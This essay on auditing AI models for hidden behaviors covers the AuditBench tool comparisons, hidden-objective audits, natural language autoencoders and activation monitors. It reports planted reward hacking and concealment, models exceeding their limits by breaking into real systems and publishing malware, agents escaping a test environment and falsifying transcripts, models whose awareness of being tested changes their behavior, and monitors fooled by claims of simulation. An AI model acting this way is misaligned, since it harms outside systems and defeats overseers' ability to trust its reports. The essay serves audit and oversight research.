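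An AI investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then wrote ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. Some tools only changed the form of the prompt. In text completion, for instance, the model continues raw text instead of answering a message, which may bring out things it conceals in conversation. Other tools read or altered the model's internals, using SAE features, steering or a second model trained to answer questions about activations.

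| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from another model | 58.0% |
| Predicting the user's next message, with prompts from another model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from another model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added little on any type of model. The average effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers planted the behavior and how thoroughly they trained the model not to confess.

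| Source of the planted behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Under 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The first average includes steering towards honesty, which lowered success on those models by 11 points, so the other four internal tools averaged higher than that figure. On the models in the last row, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these models best represents how hard future frontier models will be to audit, so an auditor can't assume that a tool that worked on one model will work on another.

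Internal concepts helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator recognized one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. SAE features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight. But with each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No internal tool helped with the models that favored Anthropic researchers. Having those models predict the user's next message helped, because they wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated users from different companies.

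### Why good evidence doesn't always lead to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without involving the investigator, whether the tools' output contained useful evidence. Some tools that did well on this check did not improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One cause is that the investigator underuses its tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it, and it succeeded no more often with that tool than with chat alone. Text completion became the best tool once another model wrote varied prompts and ran them all.

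A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. When the investigator read summaries of earlier tests, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual and missed some behaviors it normally found through chat.

The remaining cause is that checking a suspicion is easier than thinking of the right one. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. SAE features on such a model pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Similarly, ConceptX revealed gender bias more often when its user already suspected it. If an SAE showed that features for dates and family were active on rejected CVs, an auditor who already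 suspected a penalty for parental leave would see the connection, but another might think the features merely described the CVs.

People, or a more capable AI model, might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as AI agents improve. But planted behaviors may leave clearer traces inside a model than faults that arise in ordinary training, which would make real audits harder. The scoring was also generous, because the investigator didn't have to identify which of its ten guesses was right. A developer could easily dismiss an auditor who sent ten accusations, nine of them possibly false.

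### An audit in which internal concepts helped

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. The researchers had trained the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. To succeed, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

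When other researchers later gave this task to AI auditors, SAEs helped only if they had also been trained on the invented documents. The SAEs may therefore have helped mainly by finding those documents, which is little use to outside auditors, who rarely have a model's training data.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and another copy, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

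‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

so a text scores well if it contains enough information to recover the activation. The researchers report the result as

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the formula rewards a text for being true or readable. The researchers encouraged readable text by first training the describing copy on summaries written by another model.

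Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a tool that describes a model's activations in words could help an AI auditor find the model's hidden objective. The tool was trained on general text, and the auditor couldn't search the model's training data. The auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool and in less than 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's descriptions of the model's activations referred to known biases of reward models. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the auditor found, but it helped the auditor connect them to a common cause.

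This is better evidence for internal concepts than AuditBench provides, but it has weaknesses. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. When the auditor could search documents from the model's earlier training, the search worked well alone and the descriptions added nothing.

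### Proving what drove the behavior

A developer given such a description as evidence could reasonably object that it may be false. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighboring words were more often true. But they could check only claims about the text, and claims about what a model was "thinking" are much harder to verify.

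The researchers therefore used the descriptions to form hypotheses and tested them in other ways. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a calculator tool that the auditors had rigged returned 492 for an arithmetic question, but the model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

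In 2026, Anthropic disclosed its investigation of four security incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

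To test the explanation, the investigators changed the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from that point. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An overseer who tried to correct the behavior by correcting the belief would therefore have failed. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

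Tools that read the model's internals contributed less. They gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements contradicted its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It says it is less certain about the reruns and the internal readings. The reruns are probably the most useful of these methods for an outside challenge. They compare what the model does under different conditions, and someone with the transcript and permission to run the model could repeat them without seeing its activations.

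### Whether findings led to fixes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to a fix when they investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that, long before answering, the model represented the user's first language as Russian despite the English question. This led them to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They report no comparison of the model before and after a repair, but developers can still act on the finding by removing or correcting the faulty examples.

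After the security incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement did not come from finding and editing a concept inside the model.

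Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it also added an audit exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, raised the estimated risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The new estimate gives readers a more accurate description but does not correct the model.

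The card for the newer Mythos 5.2 includes a measurement based directly on internal concepts. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reads each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model's awareness of being tested shaped what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because without that information a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other test results.

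Auditors can make their tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. Signs of test awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance. The hospital's auditor has a similar reason to use altered copies of real CVs, since a model might treat obviously invented ones differently.

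### Text descriptions as monitors

Developers can also use internal readings to monitor a model while it works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

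One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

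Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The research from May suggests this is partly because the tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a long transcript. Describing only a sample of tokens takes less computation but can miss the important moment. In a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed awareness of the test less often than the model openly stated it.

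The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. A reading of a model's internals therefore seems most useful for triggering human review, which requires less certainty than blocking an action or accusing a developer.

### Who can see the evidence

Orgad and colleagues point out that most methods for reading a model's internals need its weights and activations, which limits these methods to open models. The powerful models that raise the most safety concerns are often closed. The payroll applicant can't inspect the screening model, and neither can the hospital if it rents the model from another company. The legal rights described earlier may get the applicant a list of reasons, but if the best evidence for her complaint is in the activations,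 the company she would be challenging controls it.

Even invited investigators may not get this far. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, but accepts that tools for analysing such an incident are still immature.

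Anthropic has since agreed to a broader investigation of its own incidents. METR has at least eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and can question employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic lists access to records and people, so METR may still depend on the company for readings of the models' internals.

Developers have good reasons to keep model weights and some documents inside the company. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and details of a monitor could help someone evade it. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. But these reasons don't justify preventing an auditor from running tests inside the company.

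An auditor could, for example, bring pairs of CVs to the developer's offices, choose the concepts to measure and watch the staff run the tests. The developer could keep each model version that made disputed decisions so investigators can rerun it. If the two sides disagree about secrecy, a court or regulator could examine the evidence privately, as under the GDPR ruling described earlier. Anthropic has released its code and versions of the text-description tool for several open models. Outsiders can use these to measure how often the tool is wrong, but not to inspect Claude.

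AuditBench suggests an easier place to start. Its three most successful tools don't need the model's weights or activations, but they do need access that an ordinary chat window lacks, such as raw text completion and control over the first words of an answer. A developer could give approved auditors this access under the same supervision as other security testing. The hospital's auditor may need even less, because comparing decisions on paired CVs requires only permission to run the model.
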